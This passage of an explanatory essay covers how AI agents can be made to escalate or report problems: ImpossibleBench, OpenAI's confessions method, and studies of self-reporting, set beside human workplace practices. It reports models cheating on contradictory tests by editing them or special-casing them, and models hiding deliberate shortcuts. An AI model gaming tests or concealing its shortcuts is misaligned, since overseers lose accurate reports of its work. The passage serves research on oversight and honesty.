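Sometimes an agent mainly needs a way to stop and report a problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or making the program recognize them. The instructions also told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the harness made them complete a fixed number of turns and gave them feedback on each failed submission. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

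The researchers then let the agents submit a message that flagged the task for human attention and ended the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, without further training. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on the original, solvable tasks declined only a little, so the agents apparently didn't use the option to avoid tasks that were merely difficult.

The option to flag a task made escalation easier for GPT-5 and o3, much as moving the stop button within reach would have for the Detroit worker who would have had to walk 30 paces to press it. But this was a test, so flagging a task did not affect the models' later behavior. In training, rewards for successful cheating would make the models less likely to flag tasks unless the developer also rewarded correct flags.

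### Confessions

An agent that kept quiet during a task can still admit the problem afterward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced an early method for training a model to report when it breaks instructions or takes unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* identifies the model as GPT-5 Thinking.

The model does its task and receives the usual reward. It then writes a second output, called a confession, which a separate evaluator scores only for honesty. Suppose the model earned 1 point by cheating on a program's tests. If confessing lost it that point, the model would score higher by hiding the cheating. With separate scores, it keeps the point and earns an additional reward for confessing. A false confession would also be dishonest, so the model shouldn't gain by confessing every time.

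The results seem promising. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a related method, describes the false negative rate as low, meaning the model seldom misbehaved without confessing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, when confessions failed, the model was usually confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't recognized its mistake, and was less often deliberately deceptive. Confessions therefore can't do much for an agent that doesn't notice missing information.

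eWeek points out that they also don't prevent bad behavior. A user who learns about a shortcut afterward can still fix a faulty program, but it may be too late to save a deleted database.

Other research suggests that developers shouldn't expect honest reports without training models to give them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied models that already admitted some of their failures and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only task performance. Copies with the same earlier training could end up reporting failures differently. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) asked for a self-report in the prompt, without training the model to write it honestly. The self-report mirrored the main answer, so requesting one may reveal little by itself.

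Like OpenAI's confessions, the immunity for American pilots who report their own violations to NASA separates the report from punishment. But a pilot only avoids a penalty, while the model earns a reward. OpenAI compares confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. The pilots' immunity also covers only unintentional violations, whereas confessions are meant to reveal deliberate shortcuts too.

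A model also has no independent body like NASA to report to, because its developer controls both scores. If the developer later used confessions to reduce the task reward, training would again reward the model for hiding its shortcuts. Training a model to confess also changes the same network that does the work, which could in theory make it worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays off while the model works.

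### Human practices and their agent counterparts

Several human practices carry over to agents fairly directly. Takáts's fee corresponds to a penalty for each question, and curl's limit on open code proposals resembles a cap on the number of questions an agent may ask. Toyota's delay between a call and a stop is roughly like a subagent messaging its orchestrator and working on something else until it gets an answer.

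James Reason's substitution test may work better for agents than for people. A manager has to imagine whether colleagues would have raised the same alarm, but a developer can give the same information to many copies of a model, or to different models, and count how many raise it. Penalizing failures to raise a needed alarm is also more practical in training than in the workplace.

Other practices have no real counterpart in AI training. A model has no career or job to lose, so it doesn't need anonymous reporting or a promise, like NUMMI's, to avoid layoffs. A team leader's thanks may make a worker more willing to call again, but thanking a model has no effect on training unless it changes the score.

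Toyota's team leaders also review the day's calls and remove their causes. Gkountouras and Titov automated part of this by having their describing model learn from the questions its descriptions prompted. In most other systems, a person still has to read the agents' questions and fix the instructions, tests or harness that made them necessary.
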